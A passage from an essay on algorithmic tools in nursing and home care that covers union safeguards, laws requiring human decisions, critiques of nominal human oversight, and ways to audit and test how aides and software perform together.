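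The New York State Nurses Association said that the contracts that settled its strike at large New York City hospitals in early 2026 included safeguards on AI for the first time. Nurses bargain from a stronger position than aides because the law already expects a licensed nurse to use her own clinical judgement. An aide would need a different clause that protects her if she refuses to lift a client alone or calls a nurse when the app hasn't advised it.

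Gig nurses can rarely get such a clause, because American federal law doesn't give independent contractors the right to bargain collectively. The apps may also weaken the unions of employed staff. Wells and Spilda cite a Columbia University study of Minnesota nursing homes in which workers were afraid to strike because their employer might replace them with temporary staff.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a doctor or another qualified professional, rather than AI, to make any decision by a health insurer to deny care as medically unnecessary. A 2025 Oregon law bars AI products from using the title "nurse". Such laws establish who has formal authority, but a manager could still use a target to influence that person's decisions, as naviHealth's managers reportedly did.

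### When oversight becomes a signature

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight. Green argued that people can't reliably provide this oversight, and that requiring it makes things worse because it reassures the public about a faulty system and gives the agency someone to blame. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works.

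The nursing students who watched remote monitors did far worse when the AI's prediction was wrong, even though a human was in the loop throughout. An EU platform could likewise comply on paper by paying one person to click "confirm" on every suspension.

The best argument that law can keep AI assistive is that courts and regulators can check whether a person really reviewed a decision or only clicked to approve it. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam examined how Uber had removed several drivers and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The European Union has since required platforms to have "sufficient human resources" for oversight, which an inspector could check without seeing any of the software's code. If a platform suspends 300 workers a week and employs one reviewer for 40 hours, she has eight minutes for each case. If reading a nurse's messages and shift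 history takes 20 minutes, the platform needs 100 hours of review a week, or two and a half reviewers.

The reply works for suspensions because they are fairly rare, leave a written record and can wait a day. But during visits, an agency's aides may get hundreds of alerts a week and have seconds to deal with each, so a duty to review every alert would probably produce the signatures that Green describes. For this kind of advice, it makes more sense to check how the aides and the software perform together.

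### What a company could change in the software

A published log of overrides would help with that check only if it also covered the advice that workers accepted. Suppose an agency's app makes 1,000 recommendations in a month and aides reject 60. Nurses who don't know what the app advised review those 60 cases and a random 100 of the 940 in which the aide accepted the advice. They find that the aide was right in 42 of the 60 and that the app was wrong in 12 of the 100. The 940 accepted recommendations therefore probably included about 113 mistakes, so aides caught 42 of roughly 155 errors, or 27%. Reviewing only the overrides would show that 70% were justified but would miss the errors that aides accepted.

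The agency could also exclude cancellations for illness from attendance scores, and not rate visits where the aide rejected advice and gave a reason. Facilities would fairly object that some workers will claim to be ill when they have found a better shift. An app could respond by investigating workers who cancel far more often than others, as employers have long done with sick leave, instead of deducting 85 points from everyone who cancels.

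Workers could have a say in the design of these systems before they have to use them. The European Union's directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems. Platforms with more than 250 workers in the country must also pay for an expert to advise the representatives. Smaller care platforms would not have to pay for one, so their workers would have to judge a vendor's technical claims by themselves. The OECD's experiment suggests that workers and managers can agree on a design, at least in a laboratory.

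Matching could give aides and clients more choice. An app could tell an aide when a client she knows needs a visit, let her accept or decline without affecting her score, and let the client choose between two or three aides. Part of this is practical, since nurses on the Swiss platform offered their own shifts. Some clients will use the choice to avoid aides of another race. An agency could limit this by showing clients each aide's skills, languages and past visits, but no photograph.

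The Colorado trial is the strongest evidence for giving workers advice they are free to ignore. Children did better when teams could see a score, which they could reject without penalty. But the trial varied only whether teams saw the score, so it can't show how much of the benefit depended on the absence of a penalty.

A home care agency with 20 branches could test whether penalties for rejecting alerts suppress aides' good judgement. It could give every branch the same alerts and choose ten branches at random where rejecting an alert would never affect an aide's rating or shifts. Nurses would review a sample of decisions from every branch without knowing which rule applied there. If penalties do suppress good judgement, aides in the ten protected branches should reject more alerts, and most of the extra rejections should be right. If most of them are wrong, the agency would have a good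 reason to keep some pressure on aides to comply.
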